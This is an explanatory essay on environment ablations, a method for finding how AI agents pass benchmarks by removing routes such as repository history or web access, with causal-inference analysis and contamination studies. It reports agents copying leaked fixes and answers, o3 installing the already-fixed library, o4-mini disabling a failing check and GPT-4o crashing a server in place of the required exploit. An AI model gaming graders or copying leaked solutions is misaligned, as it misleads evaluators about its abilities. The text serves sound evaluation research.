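# Environment ablations: finding out how an AI agent succeeded by removing routes to success

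## What it means to ask how an agent succeeded

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a shell, a browser or a search engine. Developers and governments judge agents by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. A score measures how often an agent reached a passing result, but not how it got there. One way to find out is an environment ablation, in which the evaluator removes or replaces one thing the agent could reach, such as a website, a file or a permission, then runs the agent again and sees how its success changes.

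One task in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, concerns a bug in Django, a public framework for building websites. Django's maintainers have since fixed the bug and published the fix online. The agent receives the unfixed code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its repair. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes an attempt at this task by Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model searched the project's change history, which came with its copy of the code, and found the maintainers' fix. It noted that its code still lacked the change, then wrote the same patch, with the same explanatory comments. The tests would also have passed if the model had worked out the patch from the code alone.

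### The parts of an agent test

The model in that run worked through software called a harness. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the arrangement as a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a set of tools. The model replies, usually with a request to use a tool, and the harness carries out the request and adds the output to the history. The loop repeats until the model replies without asking for a tool. The harness also records the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two layers of the harness, an agent harness that runs the loop and an evaluation harness that hands out tasks and grades them.

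The environment is everything the agent can reach during a run, including files, tools, websites and permissions. The transcript is the full record of the run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and their outputs.

A route is a way of reaching a passing result that depends on some identifiable part of the environment or on the model's memory. In the Django task, an agent can work out a repair from the code, read the fix in the change history, fetch it from the web if the network is open, or recall it from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

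A leak is a part of the environment that reveals the answer or the hidden tests. The change history was a leak in the Django run. Leaks can be mundane. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found the solution to one of its cybersecurity tasks in a configuration file that someone had left within their reach.

Much of the evidence about routes comes from seven benchmarks.

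- SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public Python projects. A repair passes if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others, and the agent sees neither set of tests.
- SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, follows the same design with harder tasks. Its public set has 731 of them in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.
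- BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web but easy to check.
- Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions by subject experts across many academic fields, with short answers that a grader can check.
- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. Its designers wrote them so that skilled people from other fields would mostly fail even with web access.
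- Cybench has 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the agent must exploit or analyse a vulnerable system to find a secret string, the flag.
- Terminal-Bench covers whole technical jobs at the command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model.

Both SWE-bench sets have serious defects. OpenAI audited 138 Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks are also broken. Such faults affect which routes lead to success. In one Verified problem, the hidden tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions,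 so a correct fix that uses another name fails, while a copy of the official fix passes.

### Legitimate routes and cheating

A route is legitimate if it uses the ability the test's designers want to measure and breaks none of the test's stated rules. Both conditions depend on the test, so the same action can be legitimate in one test and not in another.

In CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built it, and solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide cheating into two categories.

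Solution contamination means that the agent gets information that improperly reveals the solution, as in the Django run. CAISI distinguishes this from training-data contamination, where the model's training data already included the benchmark's material. Grader gaming means that the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. For example, when a bug made an internal check fail, OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check. On CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit one specified software flaw to produce an effect on a server, GPT-4o knocked the server offline with a flood of data without exploiting the flaw. Removing websites or files mostly helps with solution contamination, because a grader with a gap in it will keep accepting bad solutions until someone repairs it.

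CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intent determines whether an action is cheating, even if the model did not understand that it was doing something unwanted, because the concern is that the score will not carry over to other settings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses "cheating" without implying deceit, but its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* applies the word to actions that fall outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid.

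The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when the rules are badly written. CAISI's old CVE-Bench instructions limited agents to the materials they were given, although CAISI thought it perfectly reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. An agent that did so broke a rule without making the measurement less valid, so it cheated under AISI's definition but not under CAISI's. The route still wasn't legitimate, because it failed the condition about stated rules, and CAISI sensibly responded by rewriting the rule.

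### Hard cases

Reading documentation is the easiest case. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists it among the legitimate uses of the internet on cybersecurity tasks, along with "cheat sheets" for programming languages and FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers useful in cryptography challenges. FactorDB is a slightly less clear case, because the agent retrieves a ready-made answer to one part of the problem. Its use is arguably still legitimate, because the challenge lies in working out which number to factor and what to do with the factors.

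Installing a newer version of a library normally leaves the test intact if the project only depends on that library, but it leaks the fix if the library is the project under repair. CAISI had left the internet open on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the packages their tasks required. OpenAI's o3 used the same package tools to install the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair, and read the repaired code.

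Knowing that an agent read the project's later code may not be enough to tell how it succeeded. *SWE-Journey* (2026) contrasts two episodes with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first, a user wanted a module for managing accounts on network switches, and the model found the published module and copied it, as matching checksums confirmed. In the second, the benchmark's makers had generated a requirement for new axis-label controls, and the model consulted public code from the plotting library Matplotlib while building them. The first episode measures retrieval, while the second looks more like ordinary engineering because the agent still had to adapt what it read to a new requirement.

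Searching for an error message is harder to judge, because the agent cannot know beforehand whether it will find a general explanation of the error or the original bug report with the fix attached. Under CAISI's definition, the judgement would depend on whether the result gave away the solution, however innocent the query. *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about one kind of search. It counts any attempt to search or read the bug reports of the upstream project, the public original from which the task's code came.

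An agent that uses a published walkthrough of the Cybench challenge it is attempting is clearly cheating, because it gets the flag, or the steps to it, without having to discover the weakness. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) counts searching for walkthroughs as cheating, but not looking up documentation or researching general techniques, such as a known class of attack on RSA encryption. The same run can therefore include both permitted searches and searches that count as cheating.

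Researchers also disagree about cases that involve no web search. Gui treats a routine listing of the project's full change history as honest work, even if it happens to show later changes, because finding those changes is not the purpose of the command. Ludwig and colleagues count the same listing as cheating. Gui also treats recall as honest, since the knowledge was in the model before the run began, whereas Ludwig and colleagues count it as cheating once the agent writes code based on upstream code it remembers. Gui's definition suits a study of what agents go looking for, but it seems too lenient for interpreting a score, since a remembered fix inflates the score as much as a downloaded one. Because the definitions differ, cheating rates from the two studies are not comparable.

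### The objection that looking things up is normal work

Programmers routinely look things up. A programmer who finds a bug in an old version of Django will check whether the maintainers have already fixed it, and if they have, should use their fix, because rewriting it would waste the employer's money. On this view, a benchmark that penalises looking up the fix penalises good practice, and evaluators who give an agent web access should not complain when the agent uses it.

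Evaluators use old bugs because these come with a known fix and tests, but they want to predict how well an agent will fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. As CAISI points out, an agent working on an unfixed bug could not look ahead and copy someone else's solution. Copying may be sensible behavior when a solution is available, but a score earned that way is a poor guide to how the agent will do on unfixed bugs. It also makes comparisons between models misleading, because a model that keeps to the spirit of the task scores lower than one that does not.

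This reply does not justify cutting every agent off from the web. Jain accepts in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, that broad access may be part of the task when a test measures how well an agent uses the surrounding context of a real codebase. He sees a problem "when that access changes what the score means". BrowseComp tests searching, so an agent without the web would have hardly any legitimate way to succeed. Even there, a page listing the benchmark's own questions and answers would be a leak. Terminal-Bench allows internet access but gives a score of zero to any run in which the agent found the solution online. CAISI's coding tests now run fully offline, while its cybersecurity tests allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites.

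*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) forbids agents to fetch web pages during evaluation, although some bug descriptions contain links and images that an agent would need to understand the problem. The researchers judged the risk of leaks to be worse. That is defensible for a benchmark of old public bugs, but an agent that fails under this rule may have lacked information about the problem rather than the ability to solve it.

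It is partly fair to object that evaluators who leave the web open shouldn't complain when agents use it. CAISI admits that its Cybench instructions never told models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. It also learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI ran it with access. The benchmark's documentation stated no clear preference, so scores under the same name came from two different tests. Better instructions would make the agent's conduct easier to judge, but a copied fix still wouldn't be evidence that the agent can repair an unsolved bug.

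An evaluator who wants to know how an agent passed the Django task therefore has two options. The evaluator can remove the route, by stripping the later changes from the project's history or closing the network, and run the agent again to test whether it needed the fix. Or the evaluator can read the transcript, or have a language model read it, and look for where the agent found the fix, to check whether the agent used it.

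## What removing a route can prove in principle

An evaluator who removes a route and reruns the agent compares what happened with what would have happened without that route. Philosophers, lawyers and epidemiologists have long debated such comparisons, mostly using examples such as fires, gunshots and drugs. Their distinctions apply almost unchanged to agents, and they show the limits of what even a perfectly executed ablation can prove.

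### Use, need and sufficiency

Let E be the full environment and r be one route in it. Y(E) is 1 if the agent passes a task in E and 0 if it fails. Y(E without r) is the result on the same task after the evaluator removes r. We assume for now that the agent always does the same thing when given the same task in the same environment. Real agents vary from run to run, but the difficulties below would arise even if they did not.

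- Use: the agent took r in a given run. This is a fact about that run alone.
- Need: Y(E) = 1 and Y(E without r) = 0. The agent passed, and would have failed had r been absent.
- Sufficiency: the agent passes when r is the only route open to it.
- Average effect of removal: the average of Y(E) minus the average of Y(E without r) over a set of tasks, which is the fall in the pass rate.

Need is the same idea as the lawyer's "but-for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. According to *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), this is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) turn it into a "probability of necessity", the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred.

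Sufficiency is harder to test in an agent because a leak is never strictly the only route. An evaluator can close a website but cannot remove the model's ability to write code or its memory of code it saw in training. A workable substitute could be based on Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that an exposure would have produced an outcome in cases where both were absent. The evaluator would take the tasks the agent fails with every known leak closed, open one leak, and count how many the agent now passes.

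Whether an agent needed a route also depends on what the evaluator removes and what takes its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives an example in which Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if the alternative was leaving the shop with nothing, but not if the alternative was paying for the same cake. Ablations have the same ambiguity. Deleting a project's entire change history removes the later changes, which leak the fix, but also the earlier ones, which programmers have good reasons to consult. Deleting only the later changes removes the leak and little else. The two ablations can therefore give different answers about whether the agent "needed the history". An agent may also need the web without needing any particular page, if several sites carry the same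 fix.

### Pre-emption and overdetermination

An agent that has a backup route can use a route it doesn't need. Philosophers have studied this pattern closely because it is a counterexample to the simplest theory of causation, which David Hume stated in 1748. That theory defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened.

In pre-emption, one potential cause produces the effect and thereby stops another from producing it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken without it. In overdetermination, both processes run to completion. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) describes two arsonists who drop matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either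 match alone would have burned the whole forest. Neither match passes the but-for test, although the fire clearly had a cause.

Suppose the model in the Django run could have repaired the bug from the code alone, but it found the maintainers' patch first, copied it and passed. Without the later history, it would have written its own patch and still passed, so Y(E) = 1 and Y(E without r) = 1. The model used the leak but did not need it. This case is most like another of the encyclopedia's examples, in which two assassins aim at a dictator and one holds fire on seeing the other shoot. An agent that has found a finished patch has no reason to keep working on its own, so the run doesn't show that it could have written one. Overdetermination would occur if an agent read the same patch both online and in the history before writing anything. Removing either source alone would not change the outcome,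 and it may be impossible to tell which one the agent copied.

David Lewis's influential 1973 theory handles the assassins by looking at the steps between the shot and the death. Once the bullet is in the air, the other assassin has already stood down, so the death does depend on the bullet. Likewise, once an agent has pasted in a patch and stopped investigating, its success depends on that patch. This is one reason to rerun an agent from the middle of a run instead of the beginning. But Lewis's method fails for Suzy and Billy, because Billy's rock is on its way the whole time, so the shattering never depends on Suzy's rock.

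Halpern and Pearl test a cause with its backup switched off. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw. This test alone is too permissive, because if Suzy had not thrown, it would have depended on Billy's throw too. They therefore add a condition that rules out changes that interfere with the process actually at work, and applying it requires knowing which process that was. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke treats Suzy and Billy identically, so it also needs a fact such as whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Pearl compare this to a shooting in which the side where the bullet entered shows who fired it.

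Pass and fail results with and without a route don't show which route the agent took in a particular run. The transcript can show this, and sometimes the patch can too. In the Django run, the patch shared explanatory comments with the maintainers' fix. A model working from the code alone is unlikely to have written the same comments, so they are evidence that the agent drew on that fix.

Philosophers still disagree about how to define causation in general. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses pre-emption and overdetermination as its two test patterns and lists several later refinements to Halpern and Pearl's account. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects that the two main theories in this tradition are too quick to declare a cause pre-empted, and argues that such a judgment always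 requires independent evidence. That seems right for agents. If an agent had access to the fix but also did a lot of its own debugging, that access alone is no reason to dismiss the debugging as a cause of its success.

### What a zero and a fall leave open

If removing a route leaves a task's result unchanged, the agent may have ignored the route, or it may have relied on it every time and had a backup. Both cases produce the same numbers, but they differ in what the score means and in what the agent is inclined to do. A measured effect of zero is good evidence that closing this one route would not change the pass rate in this environment, but it is no evidence that the agent didn't use the route.

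The same problem affects any measure that equates contribution with the effect of removal. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) surveys methods for working out which parts of a run were worth the resources they used. It defines an event's contribution as the change in the value of the result when a neutral baseline replaces the event. By that definition, the copied Django patch contributed nothing if the model could have written its own. The definition may suit someone trying to reduce computing costs, but it is a poor way to find out whether the model copied.

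A fall in the score shows that some successes depended on the route, but not that the route was illegitimate. Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, removed tools from an agent built on GPT-4o-mini and measured how similar its answers remained to those it gave with every tool available. Removing the tool that scored as most important for a question, such as the calculator for arithmetic, reduced the similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the least important tool. Using a calculator for arithmetic is legitimate, as is consulting documentation, yet an agent that loses access to documentation may also fail more programming tasks.

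Showing that a route is a leak therefore requires knowing what it contains. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the scores of three models fell by 8, 5 and 2 percentage points after its researchers removed later changes from the projects' histories. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that a similar leak in SWE-bench Pro inflated scores by up to 6.9%. Both groups could call the difference inflation because they had looked at the histories and knew that the fixes were in them. If removing a programming manual had caused the same falls, they would not have shown that the original scores were inflated.

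### Two leaks that cover for each other

The route an agent falls back on can also be a leak. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, points out that an agent cut off from the network can still read the project's history.

Consider an invented evaluation of 100 tasks, in which the evaluator runs the agent under all four combinations of these two leaks.

| Web | Repository history | Tasks passed |
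|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 80 |
| Closed | Open | 78 |
| Open | Closed | 77 |
| Closed | Closed | 55 |

Of its 80 successes, the agent loses 2 when an evaluator closes only the web leak, 3 when the evaluator closes only the history leak, and 25 when both are closed. Twenty of those 25 tasks are lost only when both leaks are closed, because the agent can use either one to solve them. Adding the two separate results would therefore wrongly suggest that about 75 of the successes have nothing to do with leaks.

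The scores give exact counts if closing a leak never turns a failure into a pass and no task requires both leaks. Under those assumptions, the agent can pass 55 tasks without either leak, 2 only with the web, 3 only with the history, and 20 as long as at least one of the two is open. Closing only the web loses 2 tasks. Closing it when the history is already closed loses those 2 and the 20, so the score drops from 77 to 55. This experiment applies Halpern and Pearl's idea of testing a cause with its backup switched off.

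The same table also shows how often each leak is sufficient. The agent fails 45 tasks with both leaks closed. It passes 22 of those (49%) when only the web is open, and 23 (51%) when only the history is open. Each leak is therefore enough for about half of these tasks, although the agent needs the web for only 2 of its 80 successes and the history for only 3.

The remaining 55 successes can be read as an upper limit on the agent's legitimate successes under those conditions, provided that closing the two leaks did not also remove something the agent needed for honest work. The number of bugs the agent can solve by its own reasoning may be lower, because some of the 55 may be fixes the model remembers from training, and the evaluator may have missed a third leak.

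Leaks can also depend on each other. Suppose that a web page identifies which change fixed the bug, but the code of that change is available only in the history. Halpern and Pearl describe a similar version of the forest fire, in which both matches are needed to start it. If all 25 extra successes worked this way, the agent would pass 80 tasks with both leaks open and 55 in every other condition. Removing either leak alone would lower the total by 25, and adding the two losses would give 50, twice the real loss. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same double counting for steps in a run. When a failure requires two bad steps, each looks fully responsible as long as the other stays in place.

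### Shapley shares

An evaluator may still want a single number for each leak. The usual way to divide a joint effect is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share out the gains of a group among its members. Imagine closing the leaks one after the other and charging each with the tasks lost when it closes. If the web goes first, it costs 2 tasks and the history then costs 23. If the history goes first, it costs 3 and the web then costs 22. The Shapley share is the average over the two orders:

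Web: (2 + 22) / 2 = 12

History: (3 + 23) / 2 = 13

The shares add up to 25, the full cost of closing both.

For k routes, let v(S) be the number of tasks passed when only the routes in the set S are open, and let s be the number of routes in S. The share of route r is

φ(r) = Σ [ s! (k − s − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S and r) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out r. The second bracket is what opening r adds when the routes in S are already open. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the routes in S come before r. With two routes both weights are one half. With three, a route's contribution counts for a third when neither of the others is open, a third when both are, and a sixth for each case in between.

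The shares always sum to the total effect, routes that contribute equally get equal shares, and a route that never makes a difference gets zero. The method also avoids the errors of removing one route at a time, which gave 5 instead of 25 in one example above and 50 instead of 25 in the other.

But the web's share of 12 does not mean that the agent used the web to pass 12 tasks. In the two-leak example, the agent must have used the web for the 2 tasks it could pass no other way. It may also have used the web for any of the 20 tasks where the history would have worked equally well, and for any of the 55 it could have passed unaided. The four pass counts are therefore compatible with web use in anywhere from 2 to 77 of the 80 successes.

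The share also can't be used to forecast the effect of closing one route. If an evaluator closes the web and leaves the history open, the agent loses 2 tasks, not 12. The 12 is an average of two quite different effects and doesn't correspond to any condition that anyone could run. Weighting the two orders equally is a convention about fairness, with no basis in how the agent works.

Shapley shares also don't show how the routes are related. Suppose the two leaks were perfect substitutes, so that the agent passed 80 tasks with either or both open and 55 with neither. Each leak would get a share of 12.5. The shares would be the same if the agent had to combine the leaks to pass more than 55 tasks, as when the web identifies the change and the history contains it. But with both leaks open, closing one would lower the count from 80 to 55 only in the second case. Horovicz acknowledges that the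 shares do not directly measure such joint effects. With only two leaks, the four pass counts are more useful than the shares, and an evaluator who has the counts should report them.

### More than two routes

The four conditions in the table form a small factorial design, an experiment that runs every combination of the things it varies and so reveals interactions between them. Web access adds 2 solved tasks when the history is open and 22 when it is closed. The difference of 20 measures how much one leak makes up for the loss of the other.

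Testing every combination of k routes, each either open or closed, requires 2^k conditions. Three routes require 8 conditions, five require 32, and ten require 1,024. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each task per condition, five routes would take 16,000 runs.

Testing only a sample of the combinations reduces the number of evaluations. Horovicz's method always removes each tool on its own, then tests a random selection of the other subsets. With eight tools and half of those subsets, it needs about 130 evaluations instead of 256. If the proportion stays at one half, the number of evaluations still grows exponentially, and twenty tools would require more than half a million. Shah samples random orders up to a fixed limit, which makes the estimates less precise.

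Evaluators need far fewer conditions if they mainly want to know whether some leaks can substitute for others. They can run the agent with every leak open, with every leak closed, with each leak closed alone, and with each leak open alone, which takes 12 conditions for five leaks. If closing every leak lowers the agent's score by much more than the sum of the drops from closing each one alone, some leaks must be substitutes. Matching totals are weaker evidence that there are no substitutes, because leaks that work only in combination can cancel out the effect of substitutes. In practice, the condition with every leak closed is the most valuable one to add, because without it evaluators would not find the 20 hidden tasks in the example.

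Even a complete factorial design covers only the routes that someone thought to include. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long review of how to evaluate and run such systems, Jarmak (2026) stresses that the parts of an agent system interact and that results depend on the configuration in which they were measured. The web's value of 2 tasks was measured for one model, in one harness, with that particular history available. A model that can fix more of the bugs unaided might need both leaks less but use them just as often.

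### Why an average cannot label a single success

An evaluator who has found that removing the leaks lowers the score by 25 points may also want to know which of the 80 successes were due to the leaks. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that this is a different kind of question. Their example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused diabetes in the particular women before the court. Trials and population studies are relevant to the general claim. For an individual woman, we already know that she took the drug and became ill, but we don't know whether the drug caused the illness. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) describes expert testimony about groups as at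 best indirectly relevant to an individual case.

A net change in passes can hide movement in both directions. In the example, closing the web reduced the passes from 80 to 78. This may mean that 2 tasks went from pass to fail and none went the other way, but it could also mean that 22 tasks were lost and 20 gained. Closing the web can gain passes because an open web can also do harm, for instance if the agent submits a fix for a different version of the library or uses up its time searching.

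| Tasks that the agent | If the open web never does harm | If it does as much harm as possible |
|---|---|---|
| passes only with the web open | 2 | 22 |
| passes only with the web closed | 0 | 20 |
| passes either way | 78 | 58 |
| fails either way | 20 | 0 |

Statisticians call these four types compliers, defiers, always-takers and never-takers. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) uses these names and argues that attribution has to be made for each individual, because a cause in the population need not be a cause in a given case.

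The table's two columns are the extremes that Tian and Pearl's formulas allow. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still starts from their bounds. If p is the pass rate with the route and q the pass rate without it, the agent needs the route for a share of all tasks that is at least p − q (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. The upper limit holds because the agent cannot have needed the web for more tasks than it passes with the web, or for more than it fails without it. For the web, the bounds are 2 and 22 of the 80 successes. For both leaks together, where the pass rate falls from 80% to 55%, they are 25 and 45.

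The chance that a randomly chosen one of the 80 successes needed at least one leak is between 31% and 56%. Courts often ask whether a cause was more probable than not, and Tian and Pearl note that many have accepted a doubling of risk as proof. Here the pass rate with the leaks is only about 1.45 times the rate without them. The leaks added 25 points to the score, but the averages can't show whether a randomly chosen success is more likely than not to have needed one.

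The range shrinks to a single value if having the route never turns a pass into a failure. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". If it holds, exactly 2 successes needed the web and 25 needed at least one leak. The assumption is plausible for a leak that contains a complete and correct fix. It is much less plausible for the web as a whole, because the web also contains outdated advice and wrong answers.

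An evaluator can run an agent on the same task in both environments, starting afresh each time, whereas an epidemiologist can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug. If the agent always behaved the same way in a given environment, the evaluator could compare the results task by task, as Jarmak recommends, and fill in every entry in the table. Publishing the numbers of tasks lost and gained, not only the difference between them, would give readers much more information than most ablations do.

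Real agents don't behave identically on every attempt, so a changed result after removing a route may reflect only that variation. Whether the agent needed the route then becomes a question of probability. Lewis extended his theory in this direction, counting an event as dependent on a cause if its chance would have been much lower without the cause. Suppose many reruns establish that an agent passes a certain task 90% of the time with web access and 30% of the time without it. The web clearly matters for this task. But the probability that any one successful run would have failed without the web could be anywhere from 67% to 78%, and more reruns of the same kind would not narrow that range.

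Dawid and Musio say that knowing more about how the outcome came about can reduce this ambiguity, but generally cannot remove it. For agents, the transcript contains much of this information. If the agent never used the web in a successful run, removing web access would not have changed that run, unless the removal also changed something the agent could see, such as its list of tools. If transcripts showed web use in only 10 of the 80 successes, at most 10 of them needed the web, and the range of 2 to 22 would shrink to 2 to 10.

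## Experiments that block websites and search

Benchmark designers usually publish their questions and answers so that other researchers can use them. An agent with a search engine may therefore find the answers during a test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, call this problem search-time contamination, which occurs when an agent's search returns material that gives clues to an answer "by virtue of being derived from the evaluation set itself". Such material includes copies of the benchmark but not textbooks that happen to contain the answer.

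Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity, Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They chose Perplexity because its interface lets customers block certain sites, allow only certain ones, or filter pages by date. The agents answered Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

The researchers looked for leaks from Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on that site are open only to approved users, but other people had uploaded unrestricted copies. Some had removed the "canary string", a marker that helps developers keep test questions out of training data. In one run on Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer, found a different one in an unofficial copy of the exam, and submitted that instead.

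| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 84 (3.36%) | 52 (1.20%) | 42 (2.34%) |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 86 (3.44%) | 48 (1.11%) | 34 (1.90%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 80 (3.36%) | 43 (0.99%) | 74 (4.15%) |

The table gives the number and share of answers for which the agent retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark. For GPQA, each attempt counts as a separate answer, because each agent went through the questions four times.

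These rates are rough. The detector flagged an answer if the address of any retrieved page contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. It therefore missed copies on other sites, and it did not check whether a flagged page contained the question being answered. For Humanity's Last Exam, it searched for the letters "hle", which also occur in "athlete". The rates may not apply to other agents. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

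### Why comparing questions is not enough

Han and colleagues first compared each agent's accuracy on contaminated and clean questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on the contaminated questions, and Sonar Deep Research scored 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every contaminated question right, about 7 points better than on the rest, while Deep Research scored only 1.3 points higher. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions, and sometimes slightly worse.

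The trouble with this comparison is that the two groups contain different questions. Let L be an agent's accuracy on the contaminated questions with the site open, L′ its accuracy on the same questions with the site blocked, and C its accuracy on the clean questions. Then

L − C = (L − L′) + (L′ − C)

The first bracket is the effect of the leak. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two groups, which would exist even if nobody had posted the answers. Comparing contaminated with clean questions gives only the sum. To separate them, an evaluator has to measure L′ by blocking the site and rerunning the agent on the same questions.

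When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15%. On GPQA, Deep Research had seemed to gain nothing from the leak, but its accuracy on the contaminated attempts fell after the block. Those questions were probably harder for it than the others, so the extra difficulty had roughly cancelled out the leak's benefit.

However, the subsets are small. With 84 questions, the 95% margin of error on a single accuracy figure can reach 11 points either way. Han and colleagues describe the SimpleQA advantage as not statistically significant. The four attempts at each GPQA question are not independent, so the GPQA subsets contain less information than their size suggests.

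A later study, *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026), provides enough figures to calculate both brackets. It evaluated five open agents on BrowseComp with and without safeguards against leaks. The safeguards blocked Hugging Face's dataset pages, GitHub repositories and any address containing the benchmark's name, and they limited the agent's access to local files. The researchers counted a run as leaked only if a text search flagged a query or address and a language model confirmed that the retrieved content closely matched the question.

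| Agent | Share of runs with a leak | Accuracy on those questions, open | Accuracy on them, blocked | Fall after blocking (L − L′) | Lead over clean questions (L − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 45.1 | 31.8 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 26.9 | 22.6 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 4.8 | 17.4 |
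| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 25.9 | 6.6 |

The last column is calculated from the overall scores. Agents-A1 scored 63.4% overall and 91.6% on the 11.2% of runs with a leak, so it must have scored about 59.8% on the rest. Without the block, an evaluator would have estimated that the leak added 17 points on Apodex-mini's leaked questions, but blocking it lowered the score by less than 5. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the estimate would have been 7 points, but the real loss was 26. Confounding by difficulty can therefore make a leak look more or less important than it was, and an evaluator can't tell which from the first comparison alone.

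These results also show that an agent can use a leak without needing it. Apodex-mini answered 81.0% of its leaked questions correctly with the leak and 76.2% without it, so it could have passed most of them anyway. Agents-A1 lost about half of its successes without the leak. In both studies, the researchers chose questions by what the agent had retrieved, not by whether it had passed, so chance alone should not make the scores fall on a second run.

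The block changed overall scores by between 0.1 points, for Apodex-mini, and 5.1 points, for Agents-A1. Pang and colleagues had an interest in the result, since their own model, Glasseeker-9B, scored 61.6%. Agents-A1 scored higher than that before the block but fell to 58.3% after it.

### Five versions of the web

Besides rerunning the contaminated questions, Han and colleagues ran the agents on the benchmarks under five conditions.

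- **Default.** The agent can search the whole web.
- **Hugging Face blocked.** The fall from the default score measures what this one site adds when every other site is still available.
- **Only Hugging Face.** The agent has this site, its memory and its reasoning. This comes close to testing whether the site is sufficient for success.
- **Date cutoff.** The agent gets only pages dated before the benchmark's release, which should exclude copies of it and discussions of its questions but keep older sources.
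- **No search.** The agent has to rely on its memory and reasoning alone.

Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and more than twice as high on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores far less than turning off search did. The date cutoff also lowered scores on both benchmarks, but they stayed well above the scores with no search or with only Hugging Face. No condition made much difference on GPQA, which suggests that the agents could answer most of its questions without the web.

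Given the contamination rates, blocking Hugging Face should have a small effect. If accuracy falls by 15 percentage points on 3.4% of the questions, the overall score falls by about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that 3% can decide a ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, where OpenAI's o3 beat its o4-mini by 2.2 points. But the 3% is the share of questions affected, and the resulting change in the score is less than a quarter of that gap.

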